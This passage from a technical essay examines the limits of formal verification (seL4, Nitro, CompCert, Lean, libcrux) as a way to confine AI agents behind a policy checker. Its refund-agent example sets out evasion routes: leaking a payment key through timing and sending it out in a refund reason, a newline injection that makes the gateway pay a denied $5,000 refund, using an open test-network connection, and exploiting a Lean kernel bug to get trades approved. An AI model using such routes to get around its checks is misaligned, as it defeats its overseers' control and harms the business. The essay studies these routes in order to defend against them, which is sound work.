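In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed this dependence for one processor type using translation validation. Their tools convert the compiled kernel into mathematical form and try to prove that each function behaves the same as the corresponding C function in the earlier proof. The tools have to succeed again for each new version of the kernel, unlike CakeML's compiler proof, which was done once and covers all programs. But this method lets the kernel's developers keep using GCC.

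This step relies on several automatic tools, including Z3. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that Z3 and a second solver, SONOLAR, provide less assurance than Isabelle. But trusting two solvers on specific formulas seems much better than trusting an entire compiler.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still be useless for security if the specification let every program read all memory. Researchers therefore proved separately that seL4 can enforce integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities authorise, and confidentiality means that it can't learn anything without authorisation.

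Integrity carries over from the specification to the code fairly directly. Confidentiality is harder because it depends on comparing several runs, like the non-interference that Tether's monitor couldn't enforce. The specification lets the scheduler run either of two ready programs. A kernel that ran the first if a secret bit was 0 and the second if it was 1 would still refine the specification, but anyone watching the order would learn the bit. The confidentiality proof therefore has to rule out choices left open by the specification that other programs can observe.

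The agent's channel to the checker is authorised, so the agent is allowed to learn whatever the checker's answers reveal. If the checker refuses $60 under the $500 cap, the agent can work out that the running total is above $440, even though the kernel has worked correctly. Somebody has to decide what the checker may put in its replies, and the kernel's proof doesn't help with that.

### What the proofs assume

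The seL4 Foundation publishes its assumptions, which makes it possible to ask what each one would mean for the refund system:

| Assumption | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct | A switch from the checker to the agent leaves the checker's data in a register |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The agent can still read a page after the kernel has taken it away |
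| The boot code starts the kernel in the right state | The proofs begin from a state the machine was never in |
| The hardware works | A flipped bit in memory changes the running total |
| Devices don't overwrite protected memory | The network card overwrites the checker |

The last assumption is the most awkward for a system that makes payments. A network card can write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's protections, so a faulty driver could cause it to overwrite the kernel. The shop can verify the driver or use an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the configurations listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* has a proof that covers the IOMMU. It also helps to keep drivers small. One Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware.

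Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw in cache management operations, which the proof had assumed were correct. The flaw let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel, even in verified configurations for 32-bit Arm. Another flaw, also in code that the proof assumes is correct, let one virtual machine's privileged software interfere with a processor register belonging to another virtual machine. The most serious flaw let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but it affected only an unverified x86 configuration.

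The cache flaw probably wouldn't have exposed the refund system, because systems built with seL4's standard tools for fixed layouts don't give their components the capabilities the attack needs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers then audited the code outside the proofs for version 17.0.0, and Anthropic reported several of the problems they fixed. A list of assumptions helps with this kind of audit by showing auditors where to look.

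### Setting up the capabilities

seL4 enforces whatever capabilities it has, including those that somebody granted by mistake. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that building on a verified configuration doesn't by itself give a system that enforces isolation, because the design and initialisation also matter.

Slides from NICTA (2012) describe a real system with 3,600 capabilities, 3,500 objects and 2,500 lines of handwritten code to set them up. If each capability had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 3,600 were right would be 0.999^3600, or about 2.7%. Most mistakes would stop something from working and somebody would notice, but an extra capability for the payment program would cause no visible problem until an agent used it.

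A tool can build the system from a written description, and researchers have also verified this initialisation for one 32-bit Arm configuration. The shop then needs to review only the description, which is much shorter than the code, but someone still has to notice if the agent's list contains a channel it shouldn't have.

The same care applies to test environments for agents. Suppose a developer believes a test environment has no internet access, but its configuration leaves one connection open. An agent that uses the connection hasn't broken the isolation, because the configuration permits the traffic, and a verified kernel would pass the data along as specified. Checking the list of connections before the test might help, but proving more about the kernel wouldn't.

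### Which processors have which proofs

Someone who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily get a verified kernel. The proofs apply to particular configurations, and the types of processor differ:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
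| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm is recent (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*). Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists machine-code proofs only for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V. The RISC-V proof dates from 2021 and was the first for any 64-bit processor (Heiser, 2021, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*).

These differences affect the refund system if its agent needs Linux. The fully proved configurations for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V don't support virtual machines. The 64-bit Arm configuration does, but its proof stops at the C code. Most servers use x86 rather than Arm or RISC-V. All the proofs are for a single processor core, whereas a typical server has dozens. Researchers are working on a version for several cores.

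Monitors for physical machines also need a guaranteed share of the processor. The robot's braking condition assumed a check every 0.1 seconds, and a busy agent on the same computer could delay that check. An extended version of seL4, called MCS, can cap each program's processor time, for example limiting a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has proved that the C code of this version matches its specification on RISC-V, and the proof for 64-bit Arm is under way.

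Even a correct kernel can be slow, so *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) treats timing as needing its own guarantee. It describes an analysis that calculates the longest time the kernel can take. Without this bound, an engineer can't be sure that *e* in the robot's proof is really 0.1 seconds.

### Secrets that leak through timing

Programs on the same processor share its caches, which hold recently used data for quick access. If the payment program uses different parts of the cache depending on its key, another program may be able to infer something about the key from how long its own memory accesses take. Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, makes such leaks harder to avoid. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start doing it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the data may remain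 in the cache.

The confidentiality theorem remains true because it is about a formal model in which nothing takes time. Two runs with different keys can look identical in that model but take measurably different times on the real machine. The seL4 Foundation says that the proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so the theorem rules out leaks only through the channels in the model. The integrity proof doesn't need the assumption that nothing takes time, so a timing leak might reveal the payment key but wouldn't let the agent reset the running total.

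Even a slow leak could matter, because at 10 bits a second an agent would need only about 26 seconds to obtain a 256-bit key. The agent has no route to the payment service, so it would then have to get the key to someone who could use it. If the refund request has a field for a reason and customers receive that text, an accomplice could order something, ask for a refund and read the key in the reason given.

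The seL4 researchers propose a remedy called time protection. The kernel gives programs separate parts of the caches where the hardware allows it. When switching between programs, it clears the hardware state they share and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. This works only if the processor lets the kernel clear or divide all the hardware state that affects timing, and many processors don't.

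Programs that need to communicate pose a further problem, because the time a message arrives can itself carry information. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) described new mechanisms for messages that should pass information in only one direction, including through timing. The mechanisms had not yet been formally verified to enforce time protection. The refund agent also needs an answer from the checker, so its channel goes both ways, and the time the checker takes to reply may reveal information too.

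### Attacks on a helicopter and a drone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of isolation in a programme called HACMS. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. On that computer, a Linux virtual machine handled the camera, and a red team assigned to attack the system got control of it. The attackers could crash the virtual machine, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight. Linux and the camera software had no proofs, and didn't need any for this purpose, because the design assumed that an attacker might take them over.

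Much like the red team, the refund agent would have full control of one compartment and only the channels its designers had provided. DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

Anderson's complaint about tiger teams applies here too, since a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work. But these exercises ran on real hardware, with the assembly code, drivers and configuration that the proofs assume to be correct. They therefore provide some evidence about those parts, although only for the machines and attackers involved.

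### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud companies have a similar problem because they run different customers' virtual machines on the same server. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine keeps these virtual machines apart on servers with its Graviton5 processor, which became generally available in June 2026. InfoQ (2026), citing The New Stack, reports that these are the first servers in a major public cloud to use formally verified isolation between virtual machines in production.

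*Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement from the AWS team, gives the properties more precisely. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of the others unchanged. Confidentiality is a form of non-interference with exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release. The team also proved that the engine does what its specification requires, in a restricted version of Rust called μRust. The two projects compare as follows:

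| | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code | C, and machine code on two processor types | μRust |
| Size of proof | 200,000 lines in 2009, over a million now | 330,000 lines |
| Several cores | In progress | Locks and similar code proved correct |
| Access to code and proofs | Open source since 2014 | AWS promises customers access for review |

Amazon's proof is more useful to someone who rents an ordinary server, because it comes with a product that has up to 192 cores. The team used Iris and Verus for the code that coordinates those cores, and Isabelle for the rest. A reviewer would want to check that the results proved in one tool match what the proofs in another assume. A proof about μRust also depends on the compiler translating the code correctly, which seL4's machine-code proofs do not.

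The confidentiality claim needs to be read as carefully as seL4's. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) describes secrecy relative to a defined observer. If that observer can't measure time, the theorem doesn't cover timing leaks. A slide from AWS (2026) summarises the claim as no unauthorised information flow between virtual machines, which sounds broader. AWS is more careful about testing, which it says on its Compute Blog is still essential, partly because it covers parts of the system that nobody has verified yet.

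The shop could run its agent and its checker in separate virtual machines on such a server. The proof would then help protect the checker's running total from the agent. But if the agent's virtual machine had ordinary internet access and a copy of the payment key, the agent could pay refunds without contacting the checker. The shop would have to remove the key and restrict the network as well. On seL4, the same list of capabilities covers both memory and communication, which makes such a gap easier to spot.

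Neutrality, a European company, is building a cloud platform called Atoll on seL4. The company aims to extend the kernel's proof to cover isolation between customers' workloads on standard hardware.

### Which conditions a verified kernel covers

seL4 contributes most to the fifth and sixth conditions, that every action passes through the check and that the hardware, operating system and configuration leave the check intact. The kernel can enforce the effect exclusivity that PocketFlow's proof had to assume, provided that the agent's capabilities lead only to the checker and other programs the shop trusts. Its proofs replace trust in most of the operating system's privileged code, but the hardware and the list of capabilities remain assumptions. So do the drivers, if they control devices that can write to memory directly.

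The third condition, that the running program behaves like the artefact that was proved, holds unusually well for the kernel on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V. This doesn't extend to the checker, which needs its own proof and its own reliable compiler. The kernel helps a little with the fourth condition, that the facts are true, because it can identify which program sent a request, but it can't determine whether the amount is in dollars or cents. The kernel's proofs don't cover the first two conditions, that the rule expresses what the shop meant and that the policy engine applies it correctly.

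## Bugs found in software that had been verified

Valid proofs did not catch Cedar's faulty `in` operator, AuthV2's missing milliseconds or seL4's cache flaw. Three cases can't show whether verified software tends to fail in particular places. Some researchers have studied this more systematically by trying to break verified systems built by others.

### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Such a system needs a protocol, a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. IronFleet and Verdi make several servers behave like one, while Chapar guarantees only that nobody sees the effect of a change before the change itself. IronFleet's developers verified it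 with Dafny, and the other two teams used the proof assistant Coq.

The verified code in each system relies on a shim layer, a small unverified program that handles the network and the disk. The researchers read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false errors from the operating system. They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol mistakes.

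"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs: eleven in the unverified shim layer, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None was in a protocol. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified parts, had no shim bugs.

One of the eleven bugs was in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each missing entry in a log, and it ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover the function's memory use. A policy engine that searched a long history of tool calls in the same way could also crash, and the gateway would then have to treat the missing answer as a denial.

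### One newline too many

Another of the shim bugs shows how a correct server can give a client wrong answers. Verdi's client sent commands as text, with a newline between commands, but it didn't escape newlines inside the data. Fonseca and colleagues stored `value1`, `value2` and `value3` under three keys. They then asked for a key whose name contained a newline and a second command. Leaving out some identifiers, this is what happened:

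| Client asks for | Server receives | Server replies | Client reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `key1`, newline, `GET key2` | `GET key1` and `GET key2` | `value1`, `value2` | `value1` |
| `key1` | `GET key1` | `value1` | `value2` |
| `key2` | `GET key2` | `value2` | `value1` |
| `key3` | `GET key3` | `value3` | `value2` |

The server correctly answered every command it received, but the client could match replies to requests only by assuming one reply per request, so every later answer was one behind.

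In an agent's tool gateway, the analogous code writes each tool call as a message to the policy engine and reads the engine's answer. Suppose the shop's gateway sends one line for each refund, containing the amount and the reason. The agent asks for a $10 refund and gives this as the reason:

```
damaged
refund 10 late
```

The policy engine receives two requests for $10 and replies "allow" twice. The gateway reads the first reply and pays. The agent then asks for $5,000, and the engine replies "deny", but the gateway reads the leftover "allow" and pays $5,000. Proving the engine correct wouldn't prevent this, because the engine decided every request correctly. The gateway's developer could fix this by escaping newlines or by sending each message's length before the message. Numbering the requests and replies would also let the gateway detect a reply to an earlier request.

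### A verifier that accepted everything

The three bugs in the verification tools could have hidden any number of others. IronFleet's build tool checked Dafny's output to see whether a proof had succeeded, but it stopped reading at the error count and missed a later message that reported prover crashes. The second bug was that the prover packaged with IronFleet came with the wrong libraries, which made it crash. As a result, the build tool accepted and built any program, even one that asserted something false. The third bug made Dafny report success if the user interrupted it on Linux or macOS. The developers fixed all three.

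The two specification bugs made theorems too weak. In a sample client for Chapar, an assertion repeated the condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. The real server filtered out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. In a refund system, that change could cause a duplicated message to trigger a second refund.

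IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew this and that their definition of correctness didn't include it, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The theorem was true, but a programmer who used IronFleet might reasonably have expected it to guarantee more.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way. Their program Csmith generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They used differential testing, which meant compiling each program with several compilers and comparing the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

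One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found a mistranslation of this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, miscompiled a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The function should return 1, because `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, but the compiled code returned 0. CompCert had treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295 in 32 bits. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the proved stages.

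Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit a number that has to fit in 16 bits. CompCert used −44,432, although the lowest possible value is −32,768. The theorem didn't rule this out because it was about the model, which allowed numbers that the real processor can't accept. The next tool in the chain rejected the number, so no faulty program was produced.

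Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise the program. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the middle stages, as were 75 of the 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. They tested CompCert for about six CPU-years, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find a mistranslation. By then CompCert's main developer had extended the proofs to some of the faulty operations Csmith had exposed.

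CompCert did have less code that could go wrong. The compiler itself is about 6,000 lines of Coq (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*), and GCC is many times larger. Csmith also couldn't yet generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so it would have missed bugs in the handling of those features.

### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026, a public argument broke out over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) described thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of these, a mistake in the order of bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another could make the library reuse a number that must be different for every message.

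The other four were in specifications and proofs:

- The specification of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys, contained a wrong constant.
- The same specification left out a step of the calculation.
- A proof about converting ML-KEM data to bytes was false.
- A specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, a digital signature method, was wrong. This made some of the axioms about processor instructions false.

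If the running ML-KEM code is correct, no valid proof can show that it matches a specification with the wrong constant. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, reported that the build system had accepted false proofs because it didn't check them by default, which is probably why this one survived. False axioms are worse than a weak theorem, since a proof that relies on them may establish nothing about the real processor.

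Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's co-founder, answered the first reports within a week in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), writing that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He said one bug was in a fallback routine that he had written himself and hadn't been able to run on his own machines, and another was in an unverified wrapper. He also said Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely. In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software rejected his claim about the verified code and accused Cryspen of closing Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and blocking its account.

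The disagreement is partly about what counts as verified code. As Kobeissi describes them, none of his four examples is a mistake in a running program that had been proved against a correct specification, so Bhargavan's statement may still be true in that narrow sense. But a customer who chooses a library because it is "formally verified" also relies on the specifications, the axioms and the build system, and the distinction is little help if those are wrong.

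Cryspen has since changed some of its practices. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen fixed two violations of the ML-DSA standard in running code in March 2026. In its *Security Policy*, the company promises an advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026 onward. Bhargavan later admitted to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

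Bhargavan also described the bugs found in HACL\*, an older library, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C stubs, which have 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines that a compiler generates from verified code. This suggests that the proofs confined most of the bugs to a small part of the library, although Bhargavan is one of its developers and gave no total number of bugs.

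### When Lean itself is wrong

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems was that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code wouldn't learn it was verified and give up early. The agent ran the program 105.8 million times over about 19 hours.

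Testing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find a crash in the archive reader, a part nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes in size, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was 2^64 − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far more than the 23 bytes reserved. A fix was pending when the post appeared.

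The theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that files get any smaller. According to slides from Lean (2026), the program also passed zlib's test suite, which would presumably have caught that problem. But the theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

Tether depends on the same runtime because it makes its decisions by running compiled Lean code. The compiled code must also match the definitions used in the proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that didn't match its definition. Given a request for one byte at an enormous position in a string, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole string. Tether is unlikely to make such a request,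 but a mismatch in a more common function could let it allow an action that its theorems rule out.

Trail of Bits used the mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, with a command that accepts the result of running compiled code as proof of a step. Lean lists the use of this command as an extra axiom, so a careful reader could have noticed it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

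A fault discovered in July 2026 in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, gave no such warning. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean accepted it without listing any extra axioms, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. The kernel had failed to check that a reference to part of a data structure pointed to the right kind of structure. An attacker could use this to prove 0 = 1, or that an unsafe program was safe.

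Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, submitted a fix the day the bug was reported. He expected more such cases and said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Most of the bugs above left the theorems true, but this one let Lean accept false theorems. An honest mistake would hardly ever trigger it, because the attack needed two expressions built to have the same hash (a short code that the kernel uses to compare expressions). The attacker also had to run code inside Lean. The bug matters most if whoever writes a proof has a reason to cheat. In Rashie's design for financial firms, an action goes ahead if Lean accepts a proof that it complies. A trading agent that could supply its own Lean code could have used this bug to get any trade approved.

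### False assurance or fewer places to look

Kobeissi uses the term "verification theatre" for the gap between what developers claim about verified software and what they have proved. The more favourable reading, which is roughly that of Fonseca and colleagues, is that proofs push the bugs into a smaller area, which people can then test. They note that the faulty interfaces typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and that a verified component can fail only if a mistake in the code coincides with a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides it.

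They support this with 555 bug reports from four unverified distributed systems, but only 12 of those reports (2.2%) concerned protocols. If each of the eleven bugs in the verified servers had a 2.2% chance of being a protocol bug, the chance of finding none would be about 79%. On those figures, the absence of protocol bugs would be unremarkable even if the proofs had achieved nothing.

That comparison is too harsh, because most of the 555 bugs were in storage and management tools, and the prototypes had few such features. Counting only bugs in communication, recovery, logging and protocols leaves 58, of which 12 concerned protocols, and the chance of finding no protocol bugs among eleven falls to about 8%. The researchers also spent months looking specifically for protocol bugs. This is moderately good evidence that the proofs worked, but it comes from three prototypes. The unverified systems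 were larger and had many real users, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers of bugs directly.

In a mailing-list message titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would give other techniques the same resources as verification. None of these studies made that comparison, and some evidence suggests that testing would do well in it. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports a large effort to prove parts of Rust's standard library safe, which uncovered no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. The team credits the library's existing tests and analysis tools, which had apparently left few such bugs to find. The proofs still add a guarantee for inputs that nobody has tried.

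The lean-zip result is also weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it first seems. The agent's tools mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems, such as the archive reader. To measure what the theorems added, a researcher would have to test an unproved Lean version alongside the proved one and check for wrong output as well as crashes.

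CompCert provides the best evidence, since Yang and colleagues tested every compiler with the same random programs. CompCert and the record of HACL\* make the favourable reading more convincing for code that is proved against a sound specification and rechecked in every build. Kobeissi's complaint is fair when a company calls a whole library "verified". He found similar gaps in AWS's verified cryptographic library, and says the two projects differ a lot in how they document and check these gaps.

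Reducing the unverified code to a few hundred lines makes a system safer only if somebody tests those lines. If a newline gets past the gateway, an agent can get a refund it shouldn't, even when the policy engine is flawless. AI also makes it much easier for an attacker to search those lines for bugs.

### Testing the parts that proofs take for granted

Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the parts of the three systems they studied that had been assumed to be correct. Some tests run the shim layer without the verified code and check the properties that the proofs assume, such as that a message arrives as the client sent it. Others give the verifier proofs that it should reject. Together, the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A team that builds a policy engine could similarly include a false theorem in every build and stop the release if the verifier accepts it.

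Specifications are harder to test because there is usually nothing more authoritative to compare them with. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. In a 2022 case, part of the specification of a verified financial contract imposed no requirements, and the contract was deployed with a flaw that allowed double spending.

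IronSpec looks for such mistakes in three ways. An automatic check flags a specification that doesn't relate the output to the input, as in the sorting example. Developers can also write small proofs about particular cases, for example that the specification forbids an empty output when the input is [1, 6, 7, 2]. Finally, in mutation testing, the tool makes a small change to the specification and reruns the original proof.

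Developers can test a specification by making it stricter and rerunning the proof. If the proof still passes, the original specification may be too weak. A failure means the program does something that the original allowed and the stricter version forbids. For example, the shop's requirement that the refund total never exceed $500 could be changed to require that the total stay below $500. The correct checker fails the new proof because its total can reach exactly $500. A checker that denies every request passes because its total stays at zero, and that result should prompt its developer to investigate.

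This might also have exposed the empty safety condition in one of the PocketFlow proofs. If the tool had required every recorded call to be off the allowlist instead of on it, the proof would still have passed, because there were no recorded calls.

Goldweber and colleagues tried IronSpec on the specifications of six open-source verified systems, including an encryption library from AWS, and found ten bugs, with at least one in each system. They change the specification rather than the program because specifications are shorter and because the tool can automatically discard changes that only weaken the requirement. Earlier, Fonseca and colleagues changed the program instead. For one function in IronFleet, their tool needed 8,015 attempts on average to disable the filter for duplicate requests without breaking the proof. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) also uses mutation testing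 to find weak specifications in Dafny.

A person still has to decide whether each surviving change reveals a mistake, since a specification may be loose on purpose. Mutation testing can also miss a mistake that the program and the specification share. If the shop's developer forgot about vouchers when writing both, the tool could try every possible change to the $500 limit without revealing the omission.
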